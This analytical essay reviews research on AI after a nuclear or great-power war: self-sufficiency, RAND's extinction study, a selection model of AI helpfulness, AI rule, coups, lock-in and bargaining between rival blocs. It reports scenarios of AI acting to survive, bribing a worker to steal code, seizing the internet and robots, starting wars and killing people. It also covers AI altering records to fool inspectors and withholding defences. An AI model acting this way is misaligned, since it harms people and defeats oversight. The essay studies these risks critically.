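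*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to list what AI would need to keep going without people. It lists 21 technologies, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and the running of semiconductor factories. Yamakawa considers each one in four situations: people help on the spot, people help remotely, AI works alone on Earth, and AI works alone in space. He uses a five-point scale, ranging from problems that would take a few months to several years to those that might take more than a century. He concludes that complete self-sufficiency could take over a century at current technology levels, though human help could shorten this considerably.

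That estimate deserves little weight. Yamakawa drew up the list with ChatGPT and took the difficulty ratings from chatbots, so the figure reflects what language models had learned about engineering by 2024. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* also estimates that an autonomous machine industry in space is decades to a century away, even with much better robots and planning. Building one on Earth should be easier because materials are abundant and factories already exist, but a war would wreck some of those factories and scatter the people who know how they work.

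If these timescales are even roughly right, a war in the next decade or two would be far more likely to leave data centres shut down than to leave AI systems that could keep themselves running. The main reason to doubt the timescales is that advanced AI might speed up robotics and manufacturing, and neither source establishes by how much.

Yamakawa also sees the human ability to do physical work as a source of bargaining power. People might deliberately slow AI's progress towards self-sufficiency to keep that power. He warns that this could entrench hostility if the AI is trying to preserve itself, and suggests that AI might avoid the conflict by promoting the technologies it needs.

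### What it would take to kill everyone

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who examined electromagnetic pulses as a weapon against rogue AI, also led a 2025 study called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They tried to disprove this by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

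The team thought that even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The comparison with that impact is the weaker argument, because a much smaller disaster could still kill nearly everybody. The number of people and how widely they are spread is a better reason to expect survivors, and it applies equally to a war that governments start, which would probably use fewer warheads.

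The other two cases worried the team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of those alive today would leave over 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But he judges that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill close to 100 per cent. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. In the climate case, a few hundred megatons of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's description of this as a true extinction threat and its caveat that it was unclear how AI might help bring it about.

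In every case the AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, and the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing. It would also have to function without human maintainers, because it would need to keep killing people after society had begun to fall apart. The Sociable reports that in the pathogen case, the team expected the infrastructure AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died.

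A nuclear war beforehand would make it easier for the AI to hide, since few governments would still be monitoring laboratories or the atmosphere, but it would make almost every other requirement harder to meet. The climate route needs a large chemical industry, which a collapse would shut down. A pathogen spreads poorly when nobody travels, although hungry people resist disease less well. The AI would also have to manage without human maintainers from the start, whereas in RAND's scenarios it could rely on a working economy for most of the plan.

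The finding that nuclear war would probably leave survivors therefore applies only to the war itself. The RAND report also considered combinations, such as a less lethal pathogen followed by nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres, and warned that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. If a war had already reduced humanity to one billion, the pathogen that kills 99.99 per cent of people would leave 100,000. That is well above a few thousand, but they might live in scattered groups too small to last.

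The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, disputes RAND's conclusion. Its *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that loss of control makes later killing much easier. An AI that rules a population could order one part of it to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides needed only simple technology. The AI would also be in no hurry, because once people had lost control they would probably never regain it.

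This is a good criticism of how RAND framed the problem. Vermeer's team imagined an AI that has to act secretly against societies able to resist, and an AI that already governs has much less to hide. However, governing first only postpones the need for self-sufficiency. An AI that rules through human technicians can wait, but it cannot kill them until something else can do their work. If it rules after a devastating war, waiting is risky too, because its hardware is wearing out.

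Loss of control is also different from extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but have no realistic way to regain influence over the future. They argue that a case for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. By that standard, the Observatory has shown how a ruling AI could remove the first obstacle, human resistance, but not how it would reach people outside its control, of whom there might be many after a collapse.

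### A model of dependence

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us as we depend on the lower animals. This is less comforting than it sounds, because people often treat the animals they depend on badly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests Butler's idea with a model of natural selection.

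The model follows lineages of AI, which are groups of copies that share software and infrastructure, such as one model family, and can therefore all fail together. OpenAI, for example, reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, a copy can spend everything it earns on making more copies, or it can give up a fraction c of its earnings to do something useful for people. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned", referring only to what the AI does and not to its aims. Let f be the share of copies that help.

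With probability p, a cycle brings a shock that hits the whole lineage, such as a software failure or a loss of hardware or energy supplies. The lineage then needs restoring. H is how much people can restore per copy, and A is how much the lineage can restore by itself. People try to favour the copies that helped them. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s = 1 means perfect targeting and s = 0.5 means they cannot tell the two apart. In a normal cycle each unhelpful copy produces m new ones. If people give no other rewards, the lineage's long-run growth per cycle is

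p log[(1 − s)H + A + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)]

The first term covers shocks and the second covers normal cycles. A lineage that helps people gets more repairs after a shock but grows more slowly the rest of the time. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds. A lineage that multiplies for fifty cycles and then falls to zero cannot grow again, so it is worth giving up some growth for protection against shocks. The AI does not have to understand any of this, because lineages that happen to behave in ways that produce faster long-run growth come to outnumber the others.

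The share of help that gives the fastest growth is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + A/H) / (2s − 1)

where any result below zero counts as zero and any result above one counts as one. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance. The rest is what the lineage can get without helping, either because people restore unhelpful copies by mistake or because the lineage restores itself.

Setting f* to zero gives two thresholds. Helping survives only if people target their repairs accurately enough:

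s > [(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

and only if the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to what people can do for it, stays low enough:

A/H < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

Suppose that a shock comes in one cycle out of fifty (p = 0.02) and that helping costs a tenth of a copy's earnings (c = 0.10). The formula then gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy, s | Self-restoration relative to human restoration, A/H | Share of copies that help, f* |
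|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |

If the lineage cannot restore itself, help disappears once targeting falls to about 85.5 per cent. If targeting is perfect, help disappears once the lineage can do about a fifth as much restoring as people can. AI could therefore rely on people for most of its repairs and still gain nothing from treating them well, which is the model's most useful correction to Butler.

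AI's complete dependence on people still gives them some protection. Suppose the AI lineage cannot restore itself at all, and people's ability to restore it falls towards zero as their population does. If unhelpful AI drives the population down, each later shock destroys more of the AI, so the damage it does to people fades and their numbers stop falling. Lo and Zhao prove that under these assumptions, and with a limit on how strongly AI can affect human growth, AI cannot drive the human population to zero. People may still suffer badly. In one simulation, their numbers fall until the AI collapses, then recover, and then the AI grows again.

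Once AI can restore itself well enough to grow without people, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations with the same starting conditions but different shocks. In one, five shocks in the first human generation held the AI back long enough for people to flourish. In the other, there was only one shock, and the human population fell towards zero. The human side won within ten generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 such runs.

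### Applying the model to war

The shock in this model is a technical failure, and people remain to repair the damage. A war would hit both the AI and the people who repair it. Applying the model to war is therefore an inference that Lo and Zhao do not make, and some of their results apply to war better than others.

With the same values of p and c and perfect targeting, if AI's capacity to restore itself starts at a twentieth of people's capacity to restore it (A/H = 0.05), about 15 per cent of its copies help people. If a war removes four-fifths of the human capacity and leaves the AI's own capacity intact, the ratio rises to 0.25 and helping is no longer worthwhile, because people have become less useful to the AI.

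The war could easily have the opposite effect. H is the human capacity per copy, so if the war destroyed data centres as fast as it killed or scattered technicians, H would barely change. The war would probably also damage the AI's own repair robots, which would lower A. If blackouts and shortages made shocks more common after the war, repairs would be worth more. With a shock in one cycle in twenty (p = 0.05), 26 per cent of copies would help even at a ratio of 0.25.

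The effect on investment is more worrying. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage can use part of its output to build its own capacity for restoration. It switches abruptly from helping people to investing in itself once each unit of output adds more than (2s − 1)H/c units of that capacity. With H = 1 and the other values as before, the switch comes at 10 units. If war cuts H to 0.2, it comes at 2. Self-repair technology that was not worthwhile before the war could then become so, if the factories to build it still existed.

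Targeting might also get worse. It takes effort for people to judge which AI has helped them, and those who don't bother still share the benefits. In the model, natural selection removes the careful judges if everyone benefits equally. A post-war government might not even try to judge AI by whether it had helped people. If the government repaired whatever was most useful to its army, people outside the army would benefit little.

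The proof that fully dependent AI cannot eliminate people is harder to apply after a nuclear war, because it assumes that the human population would grow if AI were absent. During a nuclear winter, the population might shrink for years for reasons unrelated to AI. The proof would still show that a dependent AI could not eliminate people and survive, but it would not rule out hunger and disease killing everyone.

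The model also overstates AI's chances after a collapse. If human restoration stops completely and the lineage cannot restore itself, the next shock wipes it out. With p = 0.02, the chance of at least one shock within a human generation is 40 per cent if a generation spans 25 cycles and 91 per cent if it spans 120. Until a shock comes, copies in the model keep financing new copies from their earnings, but after a collapse nobody would be paying them or selling chips. A real lineage that depended on people would shrink steadily, and would probably disappear much sooner than these percentages suggest.

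None of the changes in behaviour would happen quickly. Natural selection needs many cycles of training and deployment, and a war that closed the chip plants would slow those down. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people lose control over which AI can spread, as could plausibly happen if governments collapsed. After 50 cycles, or one human generation, at least 87 per cent of the AI's behaviour was still helpful on average, although the long-run shares were only 20 to 48 per cent. The survivors would therefore begin with AI that behaved much as its makers had trained it to. Lo and Zhao warn that more capable systems might anticipate these pressures and change their behaviour deliberately, which would not take generations. They also describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, because nobody can yet estimate most of the quantities involved.

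The protective argument's weakest point is that it treats people as one population. In the model, the capacity to restore AI rises and falls with total human numbers. After a war, it would depend on a few thousand technicians and the farmers and power workers who supported them. The AI would stop if those people died or scattered, even if hundreds of millions of others survived. But as long as they stayed at work, an indifferent AI could let everyone else starve and lose very little.

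## How could AI come to rule after a war?

AI could rule after a war without being self-sufficient, because people could keep its machines running and carry out its orders. It might not have to seize power if desperate survivors asked it to govern. The easiest outcome to imagine, though, is a human victor who governs with obedient AI, since this requires neither a misaligned system nor a public willing to take orders from a machine. Almost nobody has studied these outcomes as the result of a war. The nearest sources are accounts of AI takeover in peacetime, one story in which a takeover leads to global war, and a RAND exercise in which players had to deal with rogue AI.

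### Three forms of rule

After a war, ordinary people might find it hard to tell who was in charge. Under human rule that depends on AI, a president, general or company head gives the orders, and AI-run weapons, police and factories carry them out. The "hyperpower" scenario in Cass-Beggs and da Mota is an example. They think whoever controlled the only superintelligence would probably come to control both the government and the AI companies, whether they started out in a firm or in a state. A government that takes its orders from an AI company also counts as this kind of rule, because people still make the decisions.

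AI could rule through a front government, in which human ministers keep their posts but AI makes the decisions. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman imagine politicians who all but promise voters that they will approve whatever their AI advisers recommend. A front government could also hide the AI's role. Under open AI rule, no person has even formal authority over the AI.

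These forms differ in what happens when the humans and the AI disagree. If the AI carries out a ruler's order after advising against it, the ruler is in control. If ministers have the legal right to reject the AI's plan but no staff or information to make another, they are a front for the AI.

The difference matters because human rulers grow old, quarrel with their allies and sometimes lose their nerve. But one form can turn into another, and a victor who lets AI interpret every intelligence report may become a front for it without noticing. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include controllable superintelligence in their scenarios mainly because some companies and governments are counting on it. They consider such control highly unrealistic if superintelligence arrives by 2030. If they are right, people who relied on superintelligence to rule might soon lose power to it.

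### Victory for an AI-armed bloc

The most direct route begins with a military victory. One bloc's AI designs better weapons, plans operations faster and runs factories with fewer workers, until the other side surrenders. The winner shuts down the loser's data centres and writes inspections into the peace terms so that nobody can build a competing system. At least at first, humans still rule, but their power depends on AI.

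Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a last step that involves no war, in which the leader keeps its lead by using superintelligence to undermine its competitors' progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country ahead in AI could also make a temporary advantage permanent in peacetime, by filing patents on an enormous scale or by shaping international rules in its own favour. A state that had just won a great-power war would find this easier, because it could dictate many of the rules.

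This can work only if the AI lead is large, survives the fighting and produces an advantage on the battlefield, and if the AI obeys. The biggest obstacle is the loser's nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that a disarming strike would almost certainly fail, the winner could not safely push a nuclear-armed rival to total defeat, because leaders who expect to lose everything have little reason not to use their weapons. The winner would probably have to stop early and accept an armed truce without a monopoly, leaving the loser with a government, an arsenal and some ability to build AI again.

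### Emergency powers

Survivors might instead hand power to AI because their own institutions had failed. Suppose a limited nuclear exchange kills much of a government but leaves some data centres with electricity. The remaining officials have to decide which towns get fuel and where the surviving doctors should go. An AI system can compare thousands of plans in an hour, and officials start to follow its plans because the districts that do so lose fewer people. The remaining members of parliament make the plans legally binding for six months, then renew them. Years later, the officials who knew how to do the work without AI have retired or died, and nobody can judge whether the plans are still good, so the government rules in name while the AI system makes the decisions.

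No source describes AI coming to rule after a war, but work on peacetime AI describes parts of how it could happen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally, warns that governments could unintentionally lose power to those companies if they came to depend on highly advanced AI for critical operations. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, power passes to the AI systems themselves. They start as political advisers who are better than people at assessing risks, winning debates and avoiding scandals, and in some countries they later run for office. Robots with legal rights eventually outnumber human voters, leaving people with little political power even as a bloc.

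The emergency route doesn't require misaligned AI, and officials, drivers and police can carry out the plans without robots. It does require electricity, communications and fairly accurate reports from the disaster area, so a full nuclear exchange followed by collapse would rule it out almost everywhere. People would also have to trust the AI. They might not if they thought AI had caused the war, and a local commander with soldiers and a grain store would have little reason to give up either.

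Elected governments do sometimes end emergency powers, as Britain did when it abolished wartime identity cards in 1952 and the last food rationing in 1954. But Britain had a civil service that could run the country without rationing. A government that no longer knew how to manage without AI might vote to end the AI's powers and then find that it still needed the AI to exercise them.

### AI that fights with human allies

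AI systems might also fight for power themselves. Critch and Tsimerman give the fullest account of how they might win, in a story where two AGI systems govern the survivors of a global war. The story begins long before the fighting.

Companies start to sell AGI, but a strong taboo develops against letting it act on anyone without their consent. Its owners therefore keep it in special facilities and hire people to carry out its instructions outside. Companies led by AGI outperform the rest, and people gradually entrust it with almost every kind of decision. Narrow AI, which does one kind of task, is exempt from these restrictions because most people mistakenly think it has no goals. Many narrow systems picked up a human-like desire to survive by learning to imitate people.

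One of these systems makes content for a social media company. It notices that viewers enjoy drone shows and fights between robots, so it emails a robotics company, which supplies drones and humanoid robots at a discount for the publicity. The AI then realises that people might switch it off, or die in a disaster and stop supplying its electricity. It decides it needs wider skills, so it sends a robot with a bag of cash to an impressionable employee of an AGI company. The employee, tempted by the money and afraid to refuse, hands over a copy of the AGI's source code. The social media AI starts up the copy and asks the AGI to take over the internet, free it from its servers and make it just as capable. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.

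More than a few per cent of people, but fewer than half, accept the new rulers as a government because they would rather join a rising power than oppose it. They include the robotics company's staff, who know what the machines can do. Those who accept the rulers fight a global war against those who reject them. A large part of humanity dies, and the side with AGI wins. Many of the survivors fall in love with AI systems whose job is to keep them quiet. The rulers kill the remaining people once they no longer need them.

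Critch and Tsimerman present this story as an answer to people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask "But how?", not as a forecast. They hope that describing such futures in public will help prevent them, but they deliberately propose no solutions. They classify the ways AI could be involved in killing everyone by who intends the deaths: nobody, states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. This story is their example of the last category.

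Several steps in the story are weak. Source code would be of little use without the trained model's parameters and enough servers to run it. An AI that announces its takeover also gives armies a reason to cut cables and bomb data centres. Critch and Tsimerman leave out nuclear weapons, although the governments that rejected the new rulers would probably have some. However, the human allies could plausibly provide the help the AI would depend on. Even 3 per cent of the world's population is about 250 million people, easily enough to guard power stations, repair servers and fight.

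Cass-Beggs and da Mota also expect a rogue superintelligence to recruit people at first, through jobs, threats or persuasion, and suggest it might offer its allies new weapons against their enemies. A government losing a great-power war would be an obvious ally to recruit, because it might accept help from an AI it did not control if the alternative was certain defeat.

An AI might start the war itself. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how the US government could respond to AI threats, suggests that a very capable system might provoke a great-power conflict as its first move against humanity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a slower approach, in which an AI spreads copies of itself across scattered data centres, takes control of robots and subdues all resistance. It then spends much longer than a human lifetime rebuilding infrastructure that only it controls.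 An AI willing to wait that long could tolerate a ruined world, provided its old hardware kept working.

#### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has run exercises on how American leaders might respond to an attack by AI, though not one that follows a war. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest.

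In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, after the government has confirmed that the attackers are AI agents nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

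The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if they blamed rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess would be harmful.

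The players also disagreed about what civilians should do, and in two of the runs they never reached agreement. Some wanted the public to help, perhaps even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could. They also wanted to strike back at the AI but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought that an AI that had already spread so widely might be nearly impossible to stop.

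The exercise is evidence of how confused a government's response could be, but it does not show that such an attack is likely, because RAND wrote the AI's early success into the scenario. A war would probably make the confusion worse, because each side would assume that the other had attacked, and a hostile AI could make a lot of progress before anyone suspected it. The players wanted a back channel to China for this kind of crisis, but two countries at war might not have one. But armies at war also disconnect important systems and guard power stations, which would make such an attack harder.

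### A coup in the disorder

A small group could use AI to take over while the survivors were still working out who was in charge. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that a few people with highly advanced AI could organise one, and that insiders or outsiders who had stolen the system might also try. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that foreign enemies might attempt a coup, and that sitting leaders might stage a "self-coup".

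A missile strike might kill the president and scatter the ministers, and several people might then claim to be the lawful successor. If the armed forces by this time consist mostly of drones and robots controlled by an AI that obeys the lawful government, somebody has to tell the AI who that is. A few officers or engineers with the right passwords could do so, and the machines could be guarding the ministries before anyone can object.

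This would work only if most of the armed forces were already automated, because human soldiers can refuse to take part. The AI would also have to obey whoever had the passwords. Developers could train it to reject unlawful orders, or require several offices to approve any major order. The approval requirement would fail if the war had killed the people in those offices. Rival commanders might also have their own AI.

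The plotters would also have trouble supervising their AI. They could not ask hundreds of experts to check its work without revealing the plot, so a misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. A coup meant to put people in charge could end with the AI ruling openly or through a front government.

### Would the weaker side's defences keep up?

Conquest by AI requires someone to get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, doubts that this would be easy. His essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises the ending of *AI 2027* in which the leading AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, because the leader's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest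 should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, telling people at once when they are infected might cut it by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 12 people would spread to fewer than one and die out. He also expects AI to find nearly all the flaws in critical software before release, and he wants people to have AI on their own devices that helps them resist manipulation. These defences would not have to be perfect, because an AI that already had a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partial failure.

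Buterin's argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities independent of the leading AI must run physical security. The leading AI must not be able to hack and disable everyone's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

The best reply came from the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, who pointed out in an online discussion of the essay that AI would have to develop these defences too, and that the best AI systems in *AI 2027* are all on the same side. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that the leader could prevent trustworthy rivals from appearing, through mergers, political manoeuvres or better products. He thought that even a rival only six months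 behind would probably lose.

Tom Davidson, another participant, replied that six months might matter little because new physical infrastructure takes years to build. To catch an AI that was holding back, he suggested asking it and a group of human experts separately for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and becoming suspicious if the AI missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that people would ever agree that an omission proved bad intent.

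Demski's point is strong because it holds even if good defences are technically possible. Those defences would work only if at least one capable AI was both trustworthy and independent of the leader. Buterin partly agrees, writing that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

None of them discusses a world after a war, and the argument depends heavily on how the war ends. In an armed truce, Buterin's objection would apply well because both blocs could go on improving their defences. It would mostly fail under a victor's monopoly, because the war would have eliminated the second-strongest AI. After a collapse, power would be local by default, and AI could not hack basic tools such as wells and rifles. But the survivors would have no factories to make sensors or vaccines, so they would have to rely on being hard to reach.

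### Lock-in

Most regimes eventually end because the ruler dies without a strong successor, soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, the economy fails or a foreign army invades. Lock-in would require a regime to become nearly immune to all of these, and advanced AI could help. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a dictator whose army and police are completely loyal drones and robots that can suppress uprisings. After the dictator's death, AI could keep enforcing the same instructions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that a faction with sole control of a superintelligence could impose its values on future generations.

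Lock-in is a matter of degree. For example, a regime with a constant 2 per cent chance of falling each year has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the regime would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

A war could make lock-in easier by removing the regime's rivals. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that legal checks would stop a faction that controlled both the most powerful AI and the army, even in an established democracy. The only reliable check may be a real division of military power. For example, several superpowers could jointly control the AI, each able to retaliate against any member that tried to seize it. A war with one clear winner would make this balance impossible. Emergency law would also help the regime, because people who have just lived through a war may accept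 curfews, censorship and constant surveillance they would have resisted before.

Ruined infrastructure would make lock-in harder. Surveillance needs cameras, networks and electricity, and robot police need spare parts. If chip plants were gone, the regime's hardware would wear out faster than the regime could replace it. Survivors in remote valleys or on distant islands might live for decades without seeing one of the regime's drones, and some might found states that could later challenge it.

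A post-war regime might therefore be fragile at first and extremely durable later. If it had a 5 per cent chance of falling in each of its first 20 years, while it rebuilt power stations and chip plants, it would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving that period. If the risk then dropped to 0.1 per cent a year, a regime that had survived would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting another century. These numbers are invented, but if the risk did fall in this way, its opponents' best chance would come early, before it could make its own chips again.

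## Would rival AI systems or AI-armed blocs fight again or settle?

If two or more powers had advanced AI after the war, there would nearly always be some settlement they all preferred to more fighting. Whether they reached it would depend on how well they could check each other's strength and trust each other's promises. AI might eventually make both easier, but it would probably make them harder in the first years after a war. These conclusions about a post-war world are inferences from theory about war in general and from evidence about AI in fiction and language-model simulations.

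### Why rational sides fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used a simple model to show when a deal would leave both sides better off than fighting.

Suppose two blocs, A and B, both claim a region that contains some of the last working chip plants. The region is worth 100 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the costs of war as shares of the prize, both sides prefer peace when A's share lies between

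p − cA and p + cB

The harm a war would do makes room for a deal, so two blocs that could still destroy each other's cities would have much more room than in this example.

The private information and commitment problems described earlier can still keep rational leaders from agreeing. Fearon adds a third obstacle, a prize that cannot be divided, though he finds it less convincing than the first two. Advanced AI affects all three obstacles.

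### Secrets and inspection

Suppose A has secretly found a way to disable B's air defences and puts its chance of winning at 0.8. B doesn't know this and thinks A's chance is 0.5. A now wants at least 70 and B wants at least 40, so no division of 100 satisfies both. A could tell B about the weapon, but B would suspect a bluff. If A proved its claim by revealing the flaw in B's software, B would fix it. Fearon argues that ignorance alone cannot explain a war, because rational leaders would talk. Something must also prevent them from telling the truth or being believed. AI could make this problem worse, because much of its military value may come from capabilities that stop working once the enemy knows about them.

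Leaders can also disagree about relative strength because war is complicated and their analysts reach different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon does not count such disagreement as fully rational. Better AI forecasts could reduce it, as Kreps hopes, but they would not reveal a secret weapon. A recent war would also reduce disagreement, since each side would have just seen what the other could do. Disagreement might therefore be smallest at the ceasefire and grow as both sides rebuilt out of each other's sight.

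In principle, a bloc could let its rival inspect the AI that commands its forces. The rival could run a copy through thousands of imagined crises, which nobody can do with a president. But these tests would not yet reveal much about what the AI would do in a real crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers two nations that sign an arms control agreement and then rely on their own AI models for decisions. It notes that no current method can verify that an advanced model will avoid choices that lead to catastrophic escalation.

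A capable AI might also deceive its inspectors. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, the US government orders two companies' AI systems to test each other for hidden aims. The misaligned one, Agent-4, has already altered its records and draws attention to the other system's most suspicious behaviour. After a week of tests, human experts still find the results ambiguous.

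Inspection would be even less useful against hidden machines. A could hand over one model and run another in a data centre that B did not know about. Brundage's proposal to account for a country's chips would be much harder to carry out after a war, because even the government that owned the missing chips might not know whether they had burned or gone into storage.

A reliable inspection would reveal more about the intentions of an AI faction than about those of a bloc commanded by people, because the systems being inspected make the faction's decisions. Even a perfect inspection of the bloc's AI would leave its commanders' intentions unknown.

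### Promises and shifts in strength

Suppose that A is rebuilding faster than B, and that its chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. A could then get 80 by fighting, so B can expect at most 20 from any deal. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, so B attacks. A would promise B more than 30 to prevent this, because a war now is worth only 50 to A. But next year A would have no reason to keep the promise.

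B has this motive whenever the shift in strength is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the shift is 30 points and the costs total 20. If war cost each side 20, the costs would total 40 and the same shift would not be enough. A could also pay B in advance by giving it everything the region produces this year. But if A then took everything from next year onwards, this year's production would have to be worth 30 of the total 100, and few territories could produce that much in a year.

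Fearon argues that a shift in power does not cause war by itself, since the rising side has good reason to offer concessions while it is weak. The risk of war arises because that side cannot commit to honoring those concessions once it is strong. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) suggests that peace among great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's argument to the period before advanced AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

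After a war, relative strength could change quickly. A bloc that had lost nine-tenths of its chips could double its computing power by adding just a tenth of its prewar stock. But if the war had closed chip plants everywhere, neither side could add much, and the balance might hold until one of them got a plant working. The most dangerous moment might therefore be when the first plant reopens.

Mistrust would make promises harder to accept. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) is one of the few works on how a catastrophe would affect later cooperation over AI. Like Cotton-Barratt, it argues that war would leave governments more hostile and in more of a hurry. Its main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons, from the Manhattan Project to the programme Pakistan began after its defeat by India in 1971. These cases show that war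 can start an arms race, but they are weaker evidence about whether the rivals will fight again.

#### Could AI make promises binding?

If A could bind itself to give B 35 next year, B would prefer that to the 30 it could get by fighting now, and A would keep 65 instead of 50. AI might make this possible. For example, A could put an AI system in charge of the deliveries, with instructions that nobody could change.

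*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that such commitments can prevent conflict but can also cause it. It suggests that Germany might have had better alternatives to war in 1914 if Russia could have credibly promised not to expand its influence. But a commitment carried out by AI may be believable only if people cannot interfere with it, which gives leaders a reason to hand over control. Payne, whose simulations appear below, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automation can also make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. After a war in which both sides had broken their promises, leaders might find that nobody believed them unless they gave AI this kind of control. If the AI were misaligned, giving it control to make peace would leave them much worse off.

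### Threats adopted early

AI that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. In the original example, A's AI might commit irrevocably to fight unless A gets 69. B would do better to accept 31 than to fight for 30. But B's AI could have committed first and demanded 49, leaving A with 51, which is slightly better than war. Each side gains by committing before the other, but if both commit before either learns what the other has done, they have demanded 118 out of 100 and must fight. Researchers who study AI conflict call this a commitment race.

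Human leaders can usually back out of such positions by claiming they were misunderstood or simply losing their nerve. An AI faction that could not change its mind could not back out, so its ability to keep promises would make it more dangerous here. It might avoid this by making a more careful commitment, such as one that takes effect only if the other side has not already made its own. But each side would then need to see what the other has committed to, which raises the problem of inspection again.

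Better reasoning alone would not remove the danger. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that cooperation is a distinct skill that intelligent systems will not necessarily acquire by learning to do other things well. It lists several causes of conflict, including incompatible hard-line commitments, false beliefs, malevolent aims and different ideas of fairness.

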